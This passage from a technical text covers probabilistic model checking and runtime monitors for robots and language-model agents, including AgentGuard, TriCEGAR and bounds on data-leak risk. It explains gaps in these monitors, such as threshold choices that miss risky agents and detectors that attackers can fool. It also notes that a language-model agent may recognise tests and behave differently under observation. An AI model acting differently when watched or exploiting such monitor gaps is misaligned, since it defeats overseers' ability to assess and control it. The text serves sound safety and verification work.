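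Koohestani illustrates this with RepairAgent, a language-model program that fixes software bugs with 14 tools. The model's states include "understand the bug", "collect information" and "try to fix the bug", and its actions are the tools. AgentGuard computes the maximum probability of a successful fix and the minimum expected number of cycles until the end. If the probability is low, a person can take over. If the expected number of cycles is high, the agent is probably stuck in a loop, and the operator can stop it. The model can also carry rewards, such as +3 for a newly passed test and −5 for a test that used to pass and now fails. If rewards had to be non-negative, setbacks would need a separate reward structure. AgentGuard is a proof of concept, and Koohestani does not measure how well its warnings work.

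When a designer is looking for a policy, the maximum describes one that the designer can install, but RepairAgent already has a policy. In Koohestani's example, after forming a hypothesis it searches the code base 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls 25% of the time. The maximum is calculated without these frequencies, as if RepairAgent chose the best tool at every step.

A corridor robot that chooses short 75% of the time and long 25% of the time shows how large the difference can be:

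| Quantity | Minimum over all policies | This robot | Maximum over all policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash probability | 0.02 | 0.107 | 0.125 |
| Probability of reaching the goal | 0.875 | 0.893 | 0.98 |
| Expected energy until it stops | 2.5 | 3.45 | 8 |

The robot achieves neither the highest success probability nor the lowest energy use. No robot can achieve both, because always choosing long maximizes the success probability, while always choosing short minimizes energy use.

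*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026), the successor to AgentGuard, treats the minimum and maximum probabilities of failure as limits on what any choice of tools could achieve. It suggests warning when the *minimum* exceeds a threshold. Such a warning is justified because, within the model, no choice of tools would bring the probability below the threshold. But the agent's own probability of failure can exceed the threshold without triggering a warning. With a 5% threshold, this monitor would not warn about the robot in the table, which crashes on 10.7% of its missions. A cautious monitor would use the maximum instead. To estimate the agent's own probability of failure, the software can weight the actions by their observed frequencies in its logs and check the induced Markov chain.

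Maximum and minimum values computed from a learned model also tend to rely on estimates that are extreme by chance. Suppose the agent has tried each of five tools twice in some state, and each really works half the time. With probability 1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.76, at least one of them has worked both times. Its estimated success probability is then 1, and the maximum relies on that estimate. A tool may also look good because the agent uses it only when the conditions are right. If RepairAgent writes a fix only after it has understood the bug, and no predicate records this understanding, the model assigns the same success probability to writing a fix straight away.

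### Learning the predicates

AgentGuard requires developers to define the states by hand and revise them whenever the agent changes. TriCEGAR learns them from the logs with a decision tree. Each branch of the tree tests a condition, such as whether the agent has written any files, and each leaf becomes a state. The software selects the condition that best predicts which tool the agent will use next. Suppose the agent reads a file in 50 of 100 recorded situations and writes one in the other 50, so the uncertainty about the next tool is 1 bit. If a condition splits the situations into two groups of 50, and the agent reads in 90% of one group and writes in 90% of the other, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits.

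This criterion suits robots whose behaviour changes with the danger. For the robot that chooses long twice and then short, the tree would separate the situations before and after the switch, a distinction the hand-made predicates missed earlier. The criterion works less well for agents that ignore a danger. If an agent e-mails confidential and public files in the same way, the tree would not separate the two cases, because the agent's next action is the same in both. Koohestani and colleagues mention the alternative of grouping situations by whether the run later breaks a rule, which requires logs that include violations.

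The "CEGAR" in the name stands for counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, the method that policy predicate abstraction uses to remove false alarms. In the January 2026 version, the refinement loop was planned but not yet implemented. The prototype learns the tree, builds the MDP from unsmoothed counts and checks it with Storm.

The prototype also flags unusual runs by multiplying the probabilities of their transitions. Longer runs have lower products, so it compares runs at fixed lengths, such as after 10 or 20 steps. These probabilities are conditional on the tool, so an agent that suddenly starts using a rarely used tool often does not look unusual as long as the tool's results are typical. In a test with 1,000 normal and 1,000 altered runs of a file-handling agent, the prototype detected runs of abnormal length and runs with an abnormal ratio of reading to writing, but it raised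 many false alarms for the ratio.

### Do language agents have too many states?

*Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) defines an agent as a set of states, a function p that turns a state into a prompt, and a function h that computes the next state from the current state and the language model's answer. Because the model samples its answer to p(s) at random, the next state follows a probability distribution that depends only on s. In this sense every language agent is a Markov chain, as long as its state includes everything that can affect later steps. But such a state hardly ever occurs twice, because a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different texts of 1,000 words. Counting transitions between these states in the agent's traces therefore can't give useful estimates of their probabilities.

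For this reason, Bhardwaj (*AgentAssay*, 2026) considers an explicit model infeasible for language agents and recommends repeated test runs with three possible verdicts (pass, fail and inconclusive). Detecting a drop of 10 percentage points in the success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario. For 50 scenarios at 5 to 15 dollars a run, that costs 25,000 to 75,000 dollars. In Bhardwaj's experiments, stopping each test as soon as the evidence was sufficient saved 78% of the runs. These tests can show that a new version of an agent is worse than the old one, but they do not give the risk from the situation an agent has reached halfway through a task, which a monitor needs.

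The usual reply is that the model only has to cover the abstract states. *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines what kind of automaton can describe an agent that consists of a finite control program, some memory and a language model that picks among permitted actions. If the memory is bounded, a finite automaton can describe all possible sequences of actions. If the agent has a call stack, the automaton needs a stack too. If the agent can freely read and write unlimited memory, some questions about its behavior are undecidable. These results cover which sequences are possible, not how likely they are. The finite automaton can also be very large, because even a bounded memory can have an enormous number of possible contents.

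*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that small automata can describe real agents. Each state is the agent's last activity, such as "search" or "edit". The automata built from twelve public collections of agent runs have between 7 and 43 states, and they can replay almost every step of runs that were not used to build them. They are also selective, rejecting every random sequence and at least 99.9% of shuffled ones in the collections tested. On one customer-service benchmark, a single automaton fitted the runs of four language models, which suggests that the tools and tasks shape the sequence of activities more than the model does.

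The model can replay a run as long as each pair of consecutive activities in it has occurred before. Cho and colleagues calculate that about 693 runs are enough to see all 51 transitions of a coding agent at least once with 95% confidence, if each appears in at least 1% of runs. Estimating the probabilities of the transitions takes more data. Knowing the last activity removes only 51% to 68% of the uncertainty about the next one, so much of the agent's behaviour depends on something else. For example, if an automaton's state records only that the agent last sent an e-mail, it doesn't show whether the agent read a confidential file ten steps earlier. The work counters the claim that no small model of a language agent exists, but whether a small model can predict a particular danger still depends on its predicates.

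### Bounding the risk without assuming independence

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses what the agent has done so far and the action it now proposes to compute an upper bound on the probability that this action would break a rule. The monitor does not predict what the agent will do later, so it needs neither a learned chain nor the Markov property.

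In their example, an agent removes personal data from file A, merges the result with file B and wants to send it to another company. A detector gives a probability of 0.9 that A is sensitive and 0.2 that B is. The redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. If these events were independent, the merged file would be sensitive with probability

0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 · 0.2 = 0.272.

But the tool may fail precisely when A is sensitive, so the probability that sensitive data from A survives could be as high as 0.1. If these cases never overlap with those in which B is sensitive, the total probability reaches its upper bound of 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A monitor that blocks at 30% stops the transfer only if it uses this upper bound. Assuming independence makes a larger difference when the agent runs the same redaction tool twice. Independence would reduce the failure probability from 0.1 to 0.01, but the errors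 may repeat, like those of the person detector described earlier.

Computing the exact bound requires solving a linear program with one variable for every combination of true and false facts, so the number of variables doubles with each additional fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues replace this program with a smaller optimisation problem that tracks only the probabilities of single facts and pairs of facts. Its result can be higher than the exact bound but never lower.

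The researchers tested the method on recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, with average computing times of 0.2 and 0.3 seconds. It blocked every action whose exact bound exceeded the limit, as the mathematics guarantees. The exact bound justified 98% to 100% of its blocks, so the approximation adds few false alarms. On one benchmark, a simulation that assumed independence missed 30% to 40% of the actions it should have blocked. However, the researchers drew the detector and failure probabilities at random and included only runs with at most 12 input facts and rules. The experiment therefore shows that the approximation is close for short runs, but it doesn't measure how often real agents leak data.

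The bound can become useless on long runs. If an agent merges 100 files that are each sensitive with probability 0.01, the bound is 1, whereas assuming independence would give 0.63. Information about which errors occur together can tighten the bound. The method also assumes that attackers cannot influence the error rates, which is false if someone can word a text so that the detector misses it. Finally, someone has to specify in advance what each tool does to the data. This is feasible for a command that copies a file, but agents often write and run their own scripts, whose effects nobody can list beforehand.

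## Testing whether the model fits the agent

A verdict applies only to the model, so anyone relying on it needs separate evidence that the agent behaves like the model. Much of this evidence can come from the logs used to estimate the model's probabilities, as long as someone examines more than the totals.

### A correct total from a wrong model

Suppose the corridor robot always chooses long, and any try that leads back to the start damages a wheel. The first try still has a 0.01 probability of ending in a crash, but each later try has a 0.04 probability. The probability of returning to the start stays at 0.5. After the first return, the probability y of eventually crashing satisfies y = 0.04 + 0.5y, so y = 0.08. The crash probability for the whole mission is therefore 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.05.

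An engineer who doesn't know about the damage counts all tries together. A thousand missions contain about 1,000 first tries with 10 crashes and 1,000 later tries with 40. The pooled crash probability is 50/2,000 = 0.025 per try, and the model's mission risk is 0.025/0.5 = 0.05, which is correct. The mean energy of 8 units is correct too. But the model also gives 0.05 after a failed try, and it is wrong about most changes to the mission:

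| Situation | Crash probability, pooled model | True crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| Mission as logged | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| After one failed try | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| A technician repairs the robot after every failed try | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| The robot switches to short after one failed long try | 0.088 | 0.073 |
| The corridor gets busier and 70% of tries lead back to the start | 0.083 | 0.103 |

The fourth row assumes the damage does not affect the short route. The errors go in both directions. An operator who used the pooled model to decide whether to make repairs would conclude that repairs achieve nothing.

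### Splitting the counts by what came before

The simplest test of the Markov property is to group the visits to a state by what happened just before and compare the outcomes. Here, 10 of 1,000 first tries crashed, compared with 40 of 1,000 tries after a failure. If both groups had the same crash probability, each of the 50 crashes would be equally likely to fall into either group, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 40 would occur only about once in 42,000 times.

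With 100 missions, the expected split is 1 to 4, and five tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven 37.5% of the time. The test needs roughly 420 missions to have an 80% chance of detecting the damage. Large models also lead to false alarms, because some of the hundreds of comparisons look suspicious by chance. Each comparison therefore needs a stricter significance level, just as each interval needs a higher confidence level when many numbers are estimated.

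*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which fits Markov chains to logs of language-model agents, tests all states at once. It compares a model in which the next state depends only on the current one with a model in which it also depends on the previous one. The second model always fits the data at least as well, so the comparison includes a charge for each extra parameter:

ΔAIC = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁),

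where ℓ is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the data, and k is its number of free parameters. A negative value means that the history matters. For the 1,000 missions above it is −16. For 100 missions with the same proportions it is +2, so the test would accept the wrong model.

The same paper also checks whether the fitted chain predicts how many steps successful runs take. On 15 artificial data sets with built-in memory, this second check rejected none of the fitted chains, while the comparison above rejected all of them. A check of this kind would also have difficulty detecting the misfit for the corridor robot. In the pooled model, 50% of successful missions succeed on the first try, and the true figure is 51.6%. Detecting that difference would take more than 7,000 successful missions.

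### Repairing the state

If the test rejects the model, the usual remedy is to put more history into the state. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, recommend adding one earlier step at a time and repeating the test until it no longer rejects the model. If it still does after many steps, they suspect that something relevant is hidden and suggest a partially observable model.

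If the corridor robot always takes the long route, the model only needs to remember the previous try. If the robot mixes routes, short tries may come between the damage and the next long try, so a memory of fixed length can miss the damage. A yes/no variable recording whether the robot has failed a long try works for every policy.

Counting is impossible if the state consists of continuous measurements such as speed and position. For such data, Shi and colleagues train one program to predict the next state from the current state and action, and another to predict the previous state and action. If the process is Markov, the two programs' errors are unrelated. The test assumes that the agent chose its actions from the current state alone, which is doubtful for logs of an agent with memory.

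Mysore (2026) tests a simpler score in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*. A first program makes a prediction from the current observation, and the score measures how much earlier observations improve that prediction. Mysore added noise with increasing memory to the observations of simulated agents. The score rose with the noise in 7 of 16 combinations of task and learning algorithm but fell in 8, mostly in tasks with few measurements, because the first program had already captured the signal. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the history doesn't matter.

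If the agent is a language model, the state will probably need to include more of its history. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) reports that once a behaviour appears in a conversation, it tends to persist in later turns. A state that records only the agent's last activity would miss this, but adding a variable for whether the behaviour has already occurred might capture it.

Sometimes the logs contain no sign of the hidden condition. In *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (2026), a damaged walking robot makes two fairly safe test movements. It records whether they succeed, how long they take, how much energy they use and how hard its legs work, and uses this to predict how it would cope with dangerous terrain. A corridor robot could make a similar test drive after each failed try.

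### Are the durations exponential?

A continuous-time Markov chain also needs exponential durations, and three checks on the field robot's logs would test this.

- Look at the shortest times. With a mean of 15 minutes, 28% of exponential recoveries take less than 5 minutes. If none of 50 logged recoveries was that short, the assumption is almost certainly false, since the probability of this is about 1 in 17 million.
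- Compare the standard deviation with the mean. For an exponential distribution they are equal.
- Sort the stints of work by how they ended. In the model, the stints that end in a fault and those that end in completion both last half an hour on average. If the completed ones are clearly longer, the job probably has a minimum length that the model lacks.

Paterson and Calinescu (2018), in *Observation-Enhanced QoS Analysis of Component-Based Systems*, measured the error caused by wrongly assuming that service times are exponentially distributed. They built a travel application from six real web services, timed each service, and put the average rates into a CTMC. PRISM predicted that the application would answer 41.5% of requests within one second, but it answered only 16.4%. For requests about day trips, the prediction was 36.3% and the actual figure was 0%, because every service has a minimum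 response time, which the exponential distribution doesn't capture. With a two-second limit, the model underestimated the share of requests answered in time, and engineers relying on it would have rejected services that met their targets.

Paterson and Calinescu reduced the total error by 84–90% by modelling the minimum time and the remaining time of each service with separate sets of phases. They refined only the services that could affect the property being checked. They also checked that the services' response times were uncorrelated, since their method does not apply if, for instance, one overloaded server slows down several components.

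Long-run probabilities depend only on the mean durations, so the original model already gave them correctly. If a new requirement has a deadline, however, the durations need to be checked again.

### Predicting runs that the model has not seen

A fitted model should also predict runs that were not used to fit it. It is *calibrated* if about 5% of the situations to which it gives a 5% crash probability end in a crash. The pooled corridor model is calibrated for whole missions. But for the 500 of 1,000 missions that return to the start at least once, it predicts 25 further crashes, and about 40 occur. Predicted and observed crash rates therefore have to be compared separately for each state in which someone will act on the prediction.

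A test based on few missions often fails to reject an inaccurate model. If the predicted risk is 5% and the true risk is 8%, a test on 100 missions at the 95% confidence level would miss the difference about four times in five.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* fitted chains to 200 runs from each of seven agent designs and predicted what share of another 200 would succeed within any given number of steps. The largest error was 0.053. With 200 runs, chance alone can cause gaps of almost 0.1, so the test could not have shown a better match. But the runs were generated from true Markov chains, so the experiment confirms that the fitting software works but does not test whether real agents are Markov.

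It is better to hold out the most recent runs than a random selection. A random half was recorded under the same weather, software version and floor polish as the half used for fitting, but these may be different in future runs.

### A search drone in PRISM and in a simulator

*A Continuous-Time Model of an Autonomous Aerial Vehicle* (Ireland, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2016) compares model checking with simulation for an early version of the search drone described by Giaquinta and colleagues. The simulator models the drone's flight, camera, gripper and battery in continuous time. The PRISM model is an MDP in which the drone moves on a grid. It can round each simulated action time down or up to a whole second, so PRISM returns a range for each result.

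| Quantity, for two objects | PRISM range | 2,000 simulated missions |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 0.661 to 0.891 | 0.875 |
| Probability of an actuator fault | 0.018 to 0.041 | 0.0335 |
| Mean mission time | 101 to 224 s | 137 s |

All three simulated values lie within PRISM's ranges, but ranges this wide would also include many wrong values. The paper gives the simulated success rate as almost 80% in its text and 87.5% in its table, and PRISM's range contains both. The simulator is set to a 1% chance of a fault per minute, which for a mean mission of 137 seconds implies faults in about 2.3% of missions, or 46 in 2,000. The paper reports faults in 3.35%, or 67 missions. Chance would rarely produce such a gap, so the mean time may leave out some missions, or the simulator may generate faults differently from its description. PRISM's range contains both fault rates, so the comparison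 could not reveal this discrepancy.

The ranges are wide partly because some actions can take zero seconds in the PRISM model, so the drone can repeat them without any time passing. In *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM*, Hoffmann, Ireland and colleagues obtained a narrower range for the probability of success, from 0.679 to 0.761, in a scenario with three objects. Checking one property of that model took 5 to 14 minutes, while simulating 10,000 missions would have taken over two weeks.

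The two methods are also not independent, because PRISM's numbers come from parts of the same simulator. Both ignore air disturbances and how a carried object's weight affects flight, and both assume that the drone notices every fault immediately. Their agreement is evidence that the step from simulator to grid lost little, but testing the simulator itself requires flying the drone.

### Robots in a cloakroom

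In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied five robots that fetch carriers in a cloakroom 3.7 metres square. The robots must never enter a red zone in front of the fire exit, and at most one may be in the amber zone around it. The researchers ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator and 10 in a detailed one, built CTMCs from the data and checked them with PRISM. They then ran five trials with real robots, tracking them with cameras.

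| Average time per 200-second trial | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| A single robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

The robots broke the rule about the fire exit by so much that every method detected it. If the rule had allowed 60 seconds in the red zone, the robots would have passed in the simulation and failed in reality. The PRISM models could not correct this discrepancy, since they reproduce the data they came from. A robot was in the red zone for 14 of 200 time steps in the model built on data from the simple simulator, and for 46 in the model built on data from the detailed one.

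Five trials are too few to measure the gap precisely, and the cameras lost track of robots 10% to 21% of the time. Even so, a fourfold difference in one of the figures is a good reason to distrust a probability based on simulation alone.

Other field trials compare policies rather than test the model's predictions. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention a real trial of underwater vehicles in which policies from probabilistic model checking outperformed hand-designed ones. This result doesn't show that the model was accurate, because a policy can be the better of two even if its predicted success probability is wrong.

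### What past data cannot reveal

Every test so far compares the model with something that has already happened.

*The environment may change.* Engineers can check for this by splitting the counts by date, as they split them by predecessor. If 65 of the last 100 long tries led back to the start, the old probability of 0.5 is no longer credible. This method detects a change only after it has affected enough runs to show in the counts.

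After an update to the agent, the engineer may have to rebuild some or all of the model. If an MDP describes the environment and the policy is separate, the engineer can keep the MDP and rebuild only the induced chain, provided that the actions still have the same effects. A chain learned from logs mixes the agent's choices with the environment's responses, so an update can invalidate the whole chain.

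*The agent, or the people around it, may behave differently under observation.* People in a corridor may keep their distance from a robot when a safety officer walks beside it. A language-model agent may recognise a test from its artificial file names. The model is then missing a state variable for whether the agent is under observation. This variable has the same value in every recorded test, so splitting the test records into groups cannot reveal its effect. Testers can compare the test records with logs of ordinary operation, or vary how obvious the test is. A difference in behaviour shows that observation matters, but finding no difference is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the agent may react to a sign that the testers did not vary.

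*A hazard may be missing from the state.* A hazard that is present on 1% of days has a 5% chance of never appearing in 300 days of logs, and a model without it would pass every test above. Incident reports and people who know the building are more likely to reveal such hazards than further fitting is. Engineers should also replay every new log through the model, because the model is wrong if the log contains even one transition to which it assigns probability zero.

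An engineer should redo the check after any change to the policy, which for a language model includes its version, prompt and parser. New hardware or a new site also requires new estimates. If a test shows that the states leave out something relevant, the engineer has to redefine them, re-estimate the probabilities and repeat the tests. If the agent is unchanged, checking a new requirement takes only a new computation, unless the requirement depends on details that nobody has tested, such as durations.

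### From symptom to test

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Totals match, but missions with an early failure end worse than predicted | History missing from the state | Split the counts by predecessor |
| Adding more history never makes the test pass | Hidden condition, such as damage | Test drives or extra sensors, then a partially observable model |
| Means match, but predictions for deadlines are wrong | Durations that are not exponential | Compare shortest times, spread and stays by how they ended |
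| Old runs match and recent ones do not | Changed environment or updated agent | Split the counts by date and version |
| Simulation matches and real runs do not | Omission shared by model and simulator | Time and count each action on the real agent |
| Test runs match and ordinary operation does not | Different behaviour under observation | Compare the two sets of logs |
| A log contains a transition that the model excludes | Missing state, action or hazard | Replay all logs through the model |

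### What a report of a result should state

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends that every estimate come with the rule that turns log entries into states, the number of states and the results of its two tests. For a safety decision, a reader also needs:

- the exact version of the agent, including any rule for invalid actions;
- the type of model, what its states record and which known hazards they leave out;
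- the source, date and number of observations behind each probability or rate, with its interval;
- the formula, and whether the result holds for every policy, for some policy or for one particular policy;
- the result with its numerical error bound and the range that the uncertain inputs allow;
- the number of runs in each test of fit, and the smallest misfit that the test could have detected;
- predicted and observed outcomes for runs not used in fitting, listed separately for the states that matter;
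- any comparison with a simulator or real trials, and which data and assumptions they share with the model;
- the changes after which the result no longer applies.
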